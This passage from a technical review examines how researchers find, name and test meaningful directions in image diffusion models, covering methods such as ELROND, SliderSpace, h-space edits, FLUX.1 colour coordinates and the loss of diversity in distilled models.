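| Square | 3 | 3 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Triangle | 4 | 4 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| Circle | 6 | 8 | 0.968 | 0.726 |

Recall and precision are always equal when the two subspaces have the same number of dimensions, so the last column adds no information for squares and triangles. For circles, the two surplus dimensions account for the whole difference between recall and precision, since 0.968 × 6/8 = 0.726.

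Moving along the surplus directions changed the pictures 6 to 9 times as much, measured by mean squared pixel difference, as moving along random directions outside the recovered space. Skierś and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to respond to directions with no counterpart in the data. Its training inputs occupied only 9 of the 64 dimensions, so nothing constrained its response to the others. Text embeddings probably leave similar gaps, so a direction can affect the network without corresponding to anything a prompt could express.

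This is the best evidence that the method recovers the right subspace, although the task was easy because the attributes were independent and the encoder was linear. The test used gradients from 20 noise levels, so it doesn't support the shortcut of using only the highest noise level in large models.

### SliderSpace and the choice of CLIP

Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, also start with thousands of pictures from one prompt, but they take their axes from CLIP. They compute CLIP vectors for the predicted clean images and run PCA on them. For each component v, they then train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small correction to the denoiser's weights. The training loss is

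1 − cos(Δφ, v)

where Δφ is the change that the adapter causes in the picture's CLIP vector. The loss is lowest when the adapter moves the picture exactly along its assigned component. Finding 64 of these "sliders" for SDXL-DMD took less than two hours on one A100 GPU. In side-by-side comparisons, people judged pictures made with randomly chosen sliders more diverse than plain SDXL-DMD pictures 72 percent of the time.

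Skierś and colleagues object that CLIP organises pictures differently from the diffusion model. PCA on CLIP vectors may miss variation that CLIP represents poorly, and may suggest axes along which the diffusion model can't vary its pictures. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's biases affect the result. When they replaced CLIP with FaceNet, a face-recognition network, they found finer facial directions for "person", which suggests that the choice of encoder hides some variation. The adapters could also add variation that the denoiser did not originally produce, because they change its weights.

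The measurements behind the objection are less convincing. Skierś and colleagues interpolated between 700 pairs of prompt embeddings and found that the resulting paths in CLIP space were far from straight, with an average cosine of −0.47 between consecutive steps. They attribute this to curvature, but consecutive steps along a smooth curve point in similar directions, so their cosine is positive. Points scattered at random around one location give about −0.5, because each step tends to undo part of the last. The result looks more like random variation between images than a difference in geometry.

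ELROND also depends on how it measures the difference between images. Squared error compares image latents position by position, so a change of background can outweigh a change in a cat's eyes. Skierś and colleagues tried three alternatives, including two that ignore position, but squared error worked best. They also used Qwen2-VL, a model that interprets images, to identify what had changed within pairs of images. It classified the main change as an attribute of the concept itself in about 97 percent of pairs for ELROND and 94 percent for SliderSpace.

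With the same amount of compute, ELROND produced more varied pictures than SliderSpace for four of five concepts, but its pictures for those four matched the prompt less well, as measured by CLIP. For the fifth concept, "car", ELROND's pictures were less varied and matched better. Larger steps along ELROND's directions increase variety and weaken the match to the prompt, so a difference in step size could explain all five results. A fairer test would compare variety after adjusting both methods so that their pictures match the prompt equally well.

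### Concept algebra

In concept algebra, researchers choose in advance which concept to vary, and they edit the denoiser's output instead of the prompt's embedding. *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) treats a prompt as a probability distribution over concepts, so "a person" leaves the person's sex open. To change a portrait's style, the researchers run the denoiser on several prompts that differ only in style. The differences between the outputs span a style subspace. At every generation step, they replace the part of the denoiser's output for the portrait in this subspace with the corresponding part from a prompt in the new style.

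This works only if the two concepts affect separable aspects of the picture. Sex and species are not separable in this way, because antlers mark a male deer but not a man. *Understanding the Limitations of Diffusion Concept Algebra Through Food* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2024) found similar problems with meals. Moving bread towards Japanese cuisine gave sushi with a bread-like surface, and moving chicken towards fast food gave a chicken-shaped burger. Sometimes chopsticks or side dishes appeared while the main food stayed the same.

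The wording of the prompts also affected how cleanly the cuisines separated. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are more distinct, was 0.33 for prompts of the form "ingredient in region cuisine" and 0.61 for "food in region cuisine made with ingredient". A subspace found this way therefore partly reflects the phrasing.

### The diversity that distilled models lose

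SDXL-DMD is distilled from SDXL to generate pictures in a few steps instead of dozens. Distilled models often produce nearly the same picture from different noise latents for the same prompt. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) distinguishes this per-prompt collapse from the loss of whole kinds of picture across a dataset. A model can produce realistic and varied pictures over many prompts but still show little variety for each one.

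The training objective helps to explain the collapse. Distribution-matching distillation, the method behind SDXL-DMD, approximately minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages log(student probability / teacher probability) over the student's own pictures. This objective penalises the student less for omitting a variation than for adding an unlikely one. If the student drops a kind of picture that the teacher makes 10 percent of the time, the penalty is about 0.11. If 10 percent of the student's pictures are of a kind that the teacher makes once in 10,000, the penalty is about 0.6.

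*Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota and Bau, 2025) traced much of the loss of diversity in distilled models to the first denoising step. The distilled student's predicted clean image already has the final layout after one step, while the teacher needs about 30 percent of its steps. In a hybrid, the teacher took the first step and the student took the rest. Over five prompts, the average DreamSim distance between images from the same prompt was 0.337 for the teacher, 0.264 for the student and 0.350 for the hybrid.

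*A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in a four-step student distilled from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. It measured diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between pictures' features in DINOv3, a vision network. Replacing the student's first step with the teacher's raised diversity from 0.214 to 0.312. The teacher scored 0.269, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a closer match to the teacher.

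They then left the student's weights unchanged and added a small constant vector to the output of each transformer block, in the first step only. For a student of FLUX.1-dev, this raised diversity from 0.158 to 0.234, closing 90 percent of the gap to the teacher. The added vectors are the same for every prompt and noise latent and make up 0.002 percent of the denoiser's parameters, so they can hardly contain the missing variety. Most of it must still have been available in the student's later steps.

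ELROND's results support the same conclusion. Skierś and colleagues generated SDXL-DMD pictures with random combinations of three embedding directions and compared them with 10,000 pictures from SDXL. The table gives FID, where lower is better. The ELROND columns use directions from the sparse autoencoder.

| Concept | SDXL-DMD alone | SliderSpace | ELROND, directions from SDXL-DMD | ELROND, directions from SDXL |
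|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 37.55 | 31.80 | 26.35 | 25.48 |
| Cat | 38.79 | 21.69 | 19.94 | 19.72 |
| Dog | 50.25 | 38.25 | 25.13 | 24.06 |
| Monster | 103.95 | 136.89 | 99.63 | 95.05 |
| Person | 86.94 | 41.52 | 38.90 | 33.61 |

FID fell by half for "dog" but barely improved for "monster". Directions from the student worked almost as well as those from the teacher, so the student could still produce much of the missing variety when its embedding changed. Drawing a new embedding shift for every picture mixes many distributions, and the mixture resembles what the teacher produces from one prompt, but this doesn't repair the student's response to noise.

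The mixture also contains more pictures unlike the teacher's. For "dog", the share of the teacher's range that the student covered rose from 0.21 to 0.61, while the share of the student's pictures that fell inside the teacher's range dropped from 0.14 to 0.11. This second share dropped for four of the five concepts. Random embedding shifts that change the pictures as much might also lower FID, and this important control is missing.

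Not every distilled model loses variety in this way. In *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured coverage with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k pictures meets the prompt's requirements. If each picture succeeds with probability q, this chance is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Suppose a student always succeeds on half the prompts and never on the others, while its teacher succeeds 30 percent of the time on every prompt. With one picture per prompt, the average pass rate is 50 percent for the student and 30 percent for the teacher. With four, the teacher's rate rises to 76 percent while the student's stays at 50.

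They compared five students with their teachers on four benchmarks, using pass@k or the expected best score among k pictures. Every student scored higher than its teacher with one picture per prompt, but the teacher overtook it within 256 pictures in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

To isolate the cause, they trained several four-step students from the same FLUX.1-dev teacher. Diversity fell sharply during training with distribution matching. A student that learned the average velocity along the teacher's path kept its diversity and finished ahead of the teacher. Few-step generation can therefore have broad coverage, at least on these tests.

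### When a variation is missing

If a survey of "A picture of a cat" in a distilled model finds no direction that leads to hairless cats, the model may never have learned to draw them. The obvious test is to prompt it with "a hairless cat", and if the resulting image shows one, the model can draw them.

A failure is harder to interpret, because a prompt can fail even when the model has the ability it calls for. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) shows this in small toy diffusion models trained on large red, large blue and small red circles. During training, interventions on the models' internal representations could produce small blue circles, a combination absent from the training data, well before ordinary prompts could.

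Hairless cats may also be too rare in the sample. If one cat in 1,000 is hairless, only about ten of ELROND's 10,000 gradients have a hairless cat as their target. If those gradients are of typical size, they contribute about 0.1 percent of the total variance, even if they all point the same way. The PCA threshold is 2.5 / 2,048, or 0.12 percent, so the analysis would probably discard the direction unless more common variation shared it. Lowering the threshold or deliberately including more hairless cats could help, but simply sampling more pictures wouldn't, because the share of hairless cats would stay the same.

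Strong guidance can make rare variations even less likely to appear. On one benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large did best with a guidance strength of 7 when they generated one picture per prompt, but a strength of 3.5 soon did better as they generated more. The stronger setting made some prompts more reliable but left more prompts with no successful picture. Anyone surveying the embedding should therefore report the guidance strength and repeat the test at a lower one.

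If the teacher generates hairless cats from the plain prompt and the student doesn't, distillation is the likely cause. The student may still be able to generate them. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) recovered varied images from two fast models, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1-schnell, by optimising the starting noise while keeping the prompt fixed. If optimised noise, a direction taken from the teacher or a first step run by the teacher brings hairless cats back, the student retains at least part of the ability but rarely shows it under ordinary sampling.

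Finally, ELROND may miss the variation even though the model can produce it. ELROND changes the vector of only one token, but the vectors of other tokens can also carry information about the cat. Its gradients describe small moves around one embedding, and hairless cats may appear only after a long move or a combination of several directions. One can check this by computing the embedding of "a hairless cat" and measuring how much of the shift from "a cat" lies inside the recovered subspace. If the prompt produces hairless cats but most of the shift lies outside the subspace, ELROND missed the variation.

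## Giving a direction or subspace a meaning and testing it

Moving along a singular direction, principal component or embedding gradient changes a picture a lot, but the methods that find these directions don't identify what the change means. Usually a researcher looks at some edited pictures and labels a direction "smile" or "age", and *SCALEX* (2025) notes that this manual inspection makes large-scale analysis difficult. The label is a hypothesis, because a "glasses" direction may also make people look older, or may work only on the faces the researcher examined. The search for meaningful directions in h-space, which began in 2022, and the more recent discovery of colour coordinates in FLUX.1 show how researchers test such labels.

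### Linear edits in h-space

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, used U-Nets that take no prompt and were trained on faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms or painted portraits. In their 256-by-256 models, the h-space activations consist of 512 numbers at each of 64 positions, or 32,768 in total. They left the weights unchanged and added a shift Δh to these activations during the early steps of generation.

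They chose the name first and then searched for a shift to match it. For a smile, they computed ΔT, the difference between the CLIP vectors of "smiling face" and "face", and ΔI, the difference between the CLIP vectors of the edited and unedited predicted clean images. A small network learned to produce shifts that minimise

1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)

with a penalty for changing the picture more than necessary.

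They applied the shift only to the predicted clean image in each DDIM step, a method they call the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp. A DDIM step uses the noise estimate twice, first to compute the predicted clean image and then to put some noise back, so shifting the estimate in both places has almost no effect. In a step from αₜ = 0.640 to αₛ = 0.643, raising the noise estimate by 1 lowers the first term by 0.601 and raises the second by 0.597, so the state changes by only 0.004. With Asyrp, the second term doesn't shift, so the state changes by the full 0.601.

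Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, shifted both terms and, after adjusting the strength, got edits that looked very similar to those made with Asyrp. Kwon and colleagues had concluded that shifting both terms can't edit the picture, which doesn't follow, because small changes in the same direction can add up over hundreds of steps.

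In Kwon and colleagues' examples, a shift found on one face had the same effect on others, and a larger shift had a larger effect. Negative multiples of the smile shift gradually moved faces away from smiling, although training had used only positive ones. Adding two shifts produced both changes at once. A single shift, averaged over 20 pictures and all the editing steps, worked almost as well as a separate one for each picture and step. The gap was larger for changes that went beyond the training data, such as turning a photographed face into a Pixar character.

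Most of this evidence consists of example pictures. Kwon and colleagues also report that their method, Asyrp, gets a higher CLIP score for smiling (0.921) than DiffusionCLIP (0.813), which retrains the whole model, but Asyrp's training directly improves that score. Human judgements are more convincing. For smiling and sad faces, 80 participants chose Asyrp's version as the more natural change 88 percent of the time.

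Shifts trained for the first six layers of the U-Net hardly changed the pictures. Shifts for the layers on either side of the bottleneck worked but were difficult to tune, and those for later layers produced severe artifacts.

The type of data mattered too. In a model trained on ImageNet, a single orange, a group of oranges, a cut orange and a segment each had a different latent representation, so the researchers had to collect similar pictures to find a direction. The claim that one shift works on every picture is therefore safest for datasets such as centred faces. Kwon and colleagues left latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion to later work, and the weak effect of swapping h-space in those models is a reason to be cautious about extending the claim to them.

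### Principal components and their side effects

Haas and colleagues looked for directions without CLIP. They generated many faces, saved the h-space activations at every step, ran PCA separately for each step, and combined matching components across steps into single directions. Several of the leading components changed pose, gender, age or smile. Random directions of the same length changed the picture only slightly at small strengths and quickly ruined it at larger ones.

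This control rules out that any shift of that size would turn a head, but matching the length puts random directions at a disadvantage. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the first component and 0.1 along most of the others. A shift of 20 along the first component is two standard deviations. A random shift of 20 moves the activations by about 0.11 along each of 32,768 axes, which is more than one standard deviation along nearly all of them. Random mixtures of the leading components would be a stricter control. If these mixtures also produced sensible changes, the subspace would be meaningful but its individual axes would not be special.

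Haas and colleagues found a direction for a chosen attribute by using a classifier to select generated faces with and without it, then subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. A smile direction stabilized after a few labelled examples in h-space but took more than 200 in the noise latent.

They then measured side effects by editing 100 faces at a time along five such directions and using CLIP to score the change in all five attributes. They also tested directions after removing their overlap with the other four, using the same kind of subtraction as LOCO Edit.

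| Edit | Intended effect, before | Largest side effect, before | Intended effect, after | Largest side effect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

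Before the subtraction, the glasses direction changed the age score twice as much as the glasses score. Someone who checked only whether the edited faces wore glasses would have accepted the label. After the subtraction, every edit affected its own attribute most, although the glasses edit still changed the hat score almost as much. Perpendicular directions in h-space can still have overlapping effects because the later layers are nonlinear. Some of the overlap may also come from CLIP, for example if its age scores tend to be higher for people with glasses.

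The unsupervised directions were harder to interpret in models trained on churches and bedrooms. Faces in CelebA are aligned, so the same position in h-space usually corresponds to the same part of the face, whereas a church door can be anywhere in the frame.

### Names that come from prompts

In a text-to-image model, a direction or subspace can be named after a concept in the prompt. In *Decoding Diffusion*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) recorded h-space activations for prompts with and without a certain concept. Raw activations vary with the noise and the step, so they compared only activations from the same random seed, recorded at the first step of a fast model that predicts the finished picture directly.

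One test used descriptions of men and women in ten professions. The researchers removed the words that indicated gender and measured how far the activations moved. If the activations moved less from the male description than from the female one, the model's default for that profession was probably male. The researchers then generated pictures from the neutral prompts and used CLIP to classify them.

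The two distances differed by 0.047 for pilots, and 1.7 percent of the pictures showed women. For teachers, the difference was close to zero, and 58 percent of the pictures showed women. Over all ten professions, the rank correlation between the difference and the share of women is −0.83. But individual predictions are rough. Chefs and doctors had similar differences (0.014 and 0.017), yet women appeared in 12 percent of the chef pictures and 45 percent of the doctor pictures.

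Changing a word in the prompt alters the activations in every layer, so a good prediction doesn't establish that h-space causes the result. Zeng and colleagues tested causation more directly by changing h-space while keeping the prompt "a photo of food". They grouped 24,700 captions by their h-space activations and added a group's average to the activations for that prompt. Adding the average for square dishes produced a square plate, and adding the averages for both square dishes and pots produced a square pot. These results are single examples.

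### The pullback metric

The next development connected h-space to the noisy picture that enters the network. In 2023, Park, Kwon and colleagues, in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, measured a small change v in the noisy state by how far it moves the h-space activations. If J is the Jacobian of the map from the noisy state to h-space, the squared length of v is

‖v‖² = vᵀJᵀJv

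This is a pullback metric because it measures a step in the input by the ordinary distance that step covers in h-space. If J multiplies one coordinate by 3 and another by 0.5, steps of 0.1 along them have lengths of 0.3 and 0.05.

As in LOCO Edit, the singular value decomposition of J pairs each direction vᵢ in the noisy state with its effect uᵢ, here a change in h-space. Park and colleagues keep the 50 strongest pairs and treat every local change in h-space as a mixture of u₁ to u₅₀. They chose 50 as the cutoff, and the approximation drops any part of a change that lies outside those directions.

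The metric also assumes that straight-line distance in h-space is meaningful. Park and colleagues base this assumption on the linear edits that Kwon and colleagues found, so any doubt about those edits in a particular model applies to the metric too.

For an edit, they invert a photograph, denoise it to a chosen noise level, change the noisy state once, and finish generation normally. Simply adding v sometimes produced noisy pictures, so they used the change that v causes in the noise estimate:

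edited state = x + γ · [ε̂(x + v) − ε̂(x)]

The directions come without names, so the researchers labelled them by looking at the results. In Stable Diffusion, the directions also depend on the prompt used to compute J. With the prompt "lion", all the leading directions made the animal in a photo look more like a lion, even though the generation used no prompt.

### Moving a direction from one picture to another

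A direction vᵢ belongs to the picture on which the researcher computed it. Park and colleagues transfer it through h-space, where they expect the geometry to be flatter:

1. Convert vᵢ into its h-space direction uᵢ.
2. Compute the 50 leading h-space directions for the new picture.
3. Project uᵢ onto the subspace they span.
4. Rescale the result to length 1. This step appears in their earlier preprint, *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023).
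5. Find the change in the new noisy state that produces this h-space direction, and apply it.

If h-space had three coordinates, with uᵢ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the new picture's leading directions along the first and third axes, the projection of uᵢ would be (0.6, 0, 0), which becomes (1, 0, 0) after rescaling. The transferred direction is 53 degrees away from the original, but its length no longer shows how much the projection removed, because rescaling has restored it to 1.

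The length is therefore worth recording before step 4. A random direction in a space of 32,768 dimensions would keep about 0.04 of its length when projected onto 50 of them. A length of 0.3 would be far above chance, but the transferred direction would still be 73 degrees from the original.

In the preprint, Park and colleagues also looked for directions that work for every picture. They compared the leading directions of 100 pictures at the highest noise level and found that the strongest ones matched across pictures much better than random directions did. They averaged the closest matches to get global directions. At lower noise levels, the singular values became more equal, so fewer directions stood out and a common set was harder to define.

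### How the directions change during generation

The leading directions in the noisy state contained mostly low-frequency patterns early in generation and more high-frequency ones later. Edits at the highest noise level changed age or species, while edits at 60 percent of the noise schedule changed details such as nose colour or facial expression.

Park and colleagues compared the h-space directions of different pictures by measuring the angles θ between their 50-dimensional subspaces:

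distance = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ₅₀²)

The distance is 0 for identical subspaces and about 11.1 if all 50 angles are 90 degrees (1.57 radians). Across pairs drawn from 15 pictures, the average distance was smallest at the start and grew as the noise fell. This fits the transfer results, which were good at the highest noise level and unsatisfactory at 60 percent of the schedule.

How much the directions changed between noise levels also depended on the complexity of the dataset. They stayed fairly similar in a model of aligned faces but changed much more in an ImageNet model, so a direction found at one step is a better guide to other steps for faces than for varied photographs.

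Park and colleagues studied the effect of prompts using 50 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Captions with more similar CLIP vectors gave more similar h-space subspaces, and the relationship was strongest early in generation. Below about 70 percent of the noise schedule, the subspaces for different prompts began to converge, which suggests that the prompt has less influence once the noisy picture contains a clear layout.

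These measurements show which directions respond strongly, but they don't test whether each one changes only a single attribute. One direction that added a beard also turned a woman into a man, probably because few women in the training data had beards. Some directions in Stable Diffusion produced abrupt changes, so even a direction with a sensible label may be useful only over a short range.

### Why U-Net results need repeating in transformers

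The pullback formula works for any layer whose output changes smoothly with its input, including a layer in a diffusion transformer. Choosing the layer is difficult because a transformer has no narrow middle. The researcher has to choose among many similar blocks and decide whether to include the text tokens along with the image patches.

Even in the chosen layer, equal distances may not correspond to similar amounts of visible change. Park and colleagues left this question open for transformers. To test it, researchers would need to repeat the h-space experiments by applying one shift to many pictures, changing its strength and sign, adding two shifts together, and comparing the results with those of random shifts.

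*FluxSpace* (2024) noted that earlier work had proposed semantic directions for several spaces but none for flow-matching transformers, and introduced a method for these transformers. The method doesn't need a bottleneck, and neither does *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025), which derives directions from the weights of a model's self-attention layers, so the directions don't depend on a particular sample of pictures.

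Work on h-space has continued alongside these methods. *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* (Jeong, Kwon and Uh, 2024) used it to put the content of one picture into another. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) uses local geometry to transfer semantic controls to diffusion features. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) found that works by different artists form separate clusters in the h-space of a latent diffusion model at several noise levels. The clusters show that h-space contains information about the artist, but establishing that the model uses this information to produce a style would require an intervention.

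### Colour coordinates in FLUX.1

Colour is easier to test than a smile because anyone can measure it in the finished picture. Pach and colleagues used 400 plain-coloured pictures to find a three-dimensional space they call the Latent Color Subspace. Lightness runs along the first component. In the plane of the other two, hue is the angle around the centre and saturation is the distance from it. They model the space as a double cone, with black at one tip, white at the other and the strongest colours around the middle.

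This is the shape of the HSL system, which describes a colour by hue, saturation and lightness. To convert between the two, Pach and colleagues encode black, white and six pure hues as reference points. A point in the subspace then has

lightness = distance from black along the black-white axis / length of the axis

saturation = distance from the axis / (R · (1 − |2 · lightness − 1|))

where R is the largest distance that the hue can reach, halfway between black and white. Hue comes from the angle, with interpolation between the two nearest reference hues.

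Suppose, to simplify, that black is at (−10, 0, 0), white is at (10, 0, 0), and the six hues lie on a circle of radius 8, with red at 0 degrees and yellow at 60. The point (−4, 2.08, 1.2) is 6 units from black along the 20-unit axis from black to white, so its lightness is 0.3. Its angle is 30 degrees, halfway between red and yellow. It is 2.4 units from the axis, and the maximum distance at this lightness is 8 × (1 − 0.4) = 4.8, so its saturation is 0.5. These values give a medium brown. Reversing the formulas converts a chosen brown into a point in the subspace.

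### Correcting for noise and predicting the final colour

Halfway through generation, the colour coordinates are still bunched together near grey. To correct for this, Pach and colleagues generated 26 plain walls in different colours and recorded, at each of 50 steps, the average position of the walls (the shift) and their average distance from it along each axis (the scale). Step 0 is pure noise and step 50 is the finished latent. A coordinate c at step k becomes

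corrected c = (c − shiftₖ) / scaleₖ · scale₅₀ + shift₅₀

On the first axis, the shift and scale are 2.568 and 1.288 at step 20, and 3.215 and 4.941 at step 50. A patch at 3.21 at step 20 is about half a scale above the average, so its corrected value is the same number of scales above the step-50 average, which is 5.68. The same calculation on all three axes turns (3.21, −2.92, 1.73) into (5.68, −4.52, 5.43).

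In the published values, all three scales at step 20 are 26 percent of their final size, and all three shifts have covered 26 percent of the distance to their final values. The flow-matching formula produces this pattern if the state is 26 percent picture and 74 percent noise and the noise averages out over the patches. Most of the correction therefore comes from how flow matching mixes pictures with noise, not from anything special in how the denoiser represents colour.

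The researchers then tried to use their formula to predict the finished picture's colour from a partly generated latent, and compared the result with the ordinary decoder applied to the same latent. The table gives the error in average colour on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is barely noticeable.

| Step | Walls: subspace | Walls: decoder | Objects: subspace | Objects: decoder |
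|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 23 | 13 | 13 |
| 30 | 7 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| 50 | 7 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The early results for walls are good, but they come from the same 26 walls that supplied the shifts and scales. The prompts for these walls also named the colour, as in "light red wall", so a guess based on the prompt alone might do well too. The pictures of single objects are a better test. On those, the subspace matched the decoder at step 10 and did worse at step 30.

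The decoder is also a weak baseline in this test because it was not trained on noisy latents. A stronger baseline would be to decode the predicted clean image, which the model can compute at every step. At step 50 no noise remains, so the errors of 7 and 10 come from the colour mapping itself.

### Changing the colour during generation

Pach and colleagues next moved the colour coordinates towards a target colour and let generation continue. Adding the same offset to every patch works early, when the average across patches carries the colour and individual patches are mostly noise, but it destroys texture later. Adjusting hue, saturation and lightness separately preserves texture but has little effect early, when most patches are close to grey. The researchers blended the two methods and applied the result once, at step 9.

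The test covered 20 objects in 51 colours with four random seeds, for 4,080 pictures. The first column of results comes from a separate benchmark, GenEval, which checks whether an object has the requested colour.

| Method | GenEval accuracy | Colour error | Hue error | Saturation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No colour specified | 9% | 42 | 86° | 59% |
| Colour named in prompt | 79% | 23 | 30° | 43% |
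| Subspace edit, object only | 68% | 14 | 14° | 37% |
| Subspace edit, whole picture | 72% | 16 | 18° | 33% |

Changing three coordinates per patch while keeping the prompt fixed raised accuracy from 9 to 72 percent, which is strong evidence that the coordinates affect colour. Prompting did better on ordinary colour names, while the edit was more precise on exact shades. The comparison gives the edit an advantage, because it receives the target's exact coordinates while the prompt contains only a name such as "dark spring green".

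Hue was easier to control than saturation. For dark colours, the total error was 16 for object edits, 18 for whole-picture edits and 17 for prompts, so editing had no clear advantage over prompting. HSL saturation is a sensitive measure for these colours, because a small change to a nearly black colour can change it a lot.

To check for side effects, the researchers converted the pictures to greyscale and compared them with the originals. The object's outline overlapped the original by 0.78 after an object edit and 0.88 after a whole-picture edit, compared with 0.60 after a change of prompt. LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, was 0.35, 0.36 and 0.49 respectively. The edits preserved more structure than prompt changes did, but an LPIPS of 0.35 is still a large difference.

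Some of these changes are consistent with the new colour. Turning a steak red made it look raw, and turning a tree stump green added moss. Recolouring a crystal ball also tinted its reflection and the smoke around it. The denoiser evidently uses the new colour when it generates the rest of the image. Editing at steps 20 to 25 with more accurate object outlines preserved fine details much better, because less of the image was still to be determined.

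### What the solid colours build in

The researchers sampled the 400 colours evenly across hue, saturation and value, a system closely related to HSL. A PCA on the raw red, green and blue values of such colours, without an encoder, would give much the same structure. The first of its three components would run from black to white and explain about 73 percent of the variance, and the hues would form a ring around that axis.

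Any encoder that encodes colour roughly linearly, without stretching some colours far more than others, will therefore produce a lightness axis and a ring of hues. The PCA shows that the FLUX.1 encoder treats plain colours in nearly this way, but not that the model has learned HSL in particular. It would be useful to fit a linear map from the three coordinates to red, green and blue, and check whether it predicts new colours better than the double cone does.

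Solid colours also lack the variation found within real patches. A patch of a zebra may contain both black and white, with grey as the average. Shadows and reflections also vary the colour, and other dimensions of the latent may carry some of this variation. Repeating the analysis on photographs, using the measured average colour of each patch, would show whether the same three directions still describe that average best. Whatever a new PCA would find, the interventions already show that the directions are useful in complex pictures.

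The subspace belongs to the encoder, because the 400 pictures never passed through the denoiser. Pach and colleagues repeated the PCA on the encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 and again found three components with a similar arrangement. These results support a general claim about image encoders, but the repeats did not include prediction or intervention.

The denoiser has to produce latents that the decoder can turn into images, so its output must follow this colour code. The raw steak and the tinted smoke show that the denoiser also responds to the code in its input. Neither result shows whether the layers in between arrange colours in a ring. Finding out would require analysing their activations.

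### A procedure for testing a label

1. **Name.** Write down what the direction should change and what it should leave alone before looking at new pictures. "Adds glasses without changing age, gender or hats" is testable, while "glasses" is too loose. If CLIP helped to find the direction, use people or a different network to judge it.
2. **Predict.** Read the coordinate on pictures that played no part in finding or calibrating the direction, and use it to predict a measured property. Compare the result with the simplest alternative, such as a guess from the prompt.
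3. **Intervene.** Change only this coordinate and keep the noise latent, prompt and sampler fixed. Try several strengths and both signs. Compare the effect with random shifts scaled to the normal variation of the activations, and with random mixtures of other strong directions.
4. **Check side effects.** Measure every attribute on the list, not just the intended one. For Haas and colleagues' glasses edit, the largest side effect was 2.1 times the intended effect before the subtraction and 0.95 times afterwards. Greyscale comparisons or object outlines can do the same job when the label is a colour.
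5. **Repeat on new pictures.** Use unselected noise latents and several prompts, and count the failures. If an edit works on 45 of 50 pictures, the true success rate is probably between 79 and 96 percent. An edit that works on faces but fails on dogs needs a narrower label, such as "smile on a human face".

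## Testing what a probe says about the model's internal representations

Even when a direction has the right name, works on new pictures and causes few side effects, it may still be unclear how the network handles the attribute. Suppose moving along a line between two noise latents turns a frown into a smile in small, even steps. The model represents smiling as a direction only if some layer's activations encode the degree of smiling along a straight line and later layers use that line to draw the mouth. The pictures alone can't establish any of this, because a smooth map from noise to pictures can produce the same sequence in other ways.

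### What a probe can read from pure noise

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeds to Semantics*, asked how early in generation one can predict a property of the finished picture. An obvious measure is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. They prove that it can't answer the question. Under DDIM, the state at any step determines the finished picture, and a fixed classifier then determines the label. Someone who knows the state therefore has no uncertainty left about the label:

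information = H(label) − H(label given state) = H(label) − 0

Here H is the uncertainty in bits. With ten equally common classes, the finished picture and the noise latent each carry 3.32 bits of information about the label. Mutual information is at its maximum from the start, so it can't show when the label becomes readable.

They instead measure semantic accessibility, which is how well a probe, a classifier trained to predict the label from the state, does on new samples. They tested small models that take no prompt, on pictures of at most 64 by 64 pixels. They generated 500,000 pictures for each of three ten-class datasets and 170,000 faces with a CelebA model. They also grouped the pictures by how confident the labelling classifier was and trained separate probes for each group. The table gives the probes' accuracy from the noise latent, except in the last column.

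| Dataset | Chance | All groups | Most confident group | Least confident group | Least confident group, from finished picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10% | 60.9% | 84.2% | 29.2% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10% | 62.0% | 81.4% | 43.6% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 34.2% | 47.0% | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| CelebA | 50% | 60.9% (Smiling) | 74.3–89.2% (seven attributes) | 48.9–52.2% | 61.3–86.4% |

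A probe can thus partly recover the label from pure noise, before the denoiser has run. The differences between confidence groups are harder to interpret because the same classifier supplied both the label and the confidence, so labels with low confidence are doubtful. On CIFAR-10, a probe given the finished image agrees with the least confident labels only 41 percent of the time. Agreement is 94 percent on MNIST, so doubtful labels explain little of the drop from 84 to 29 percent on that dataset, although one of the three training runs behind the 29 percent figure partly failed.

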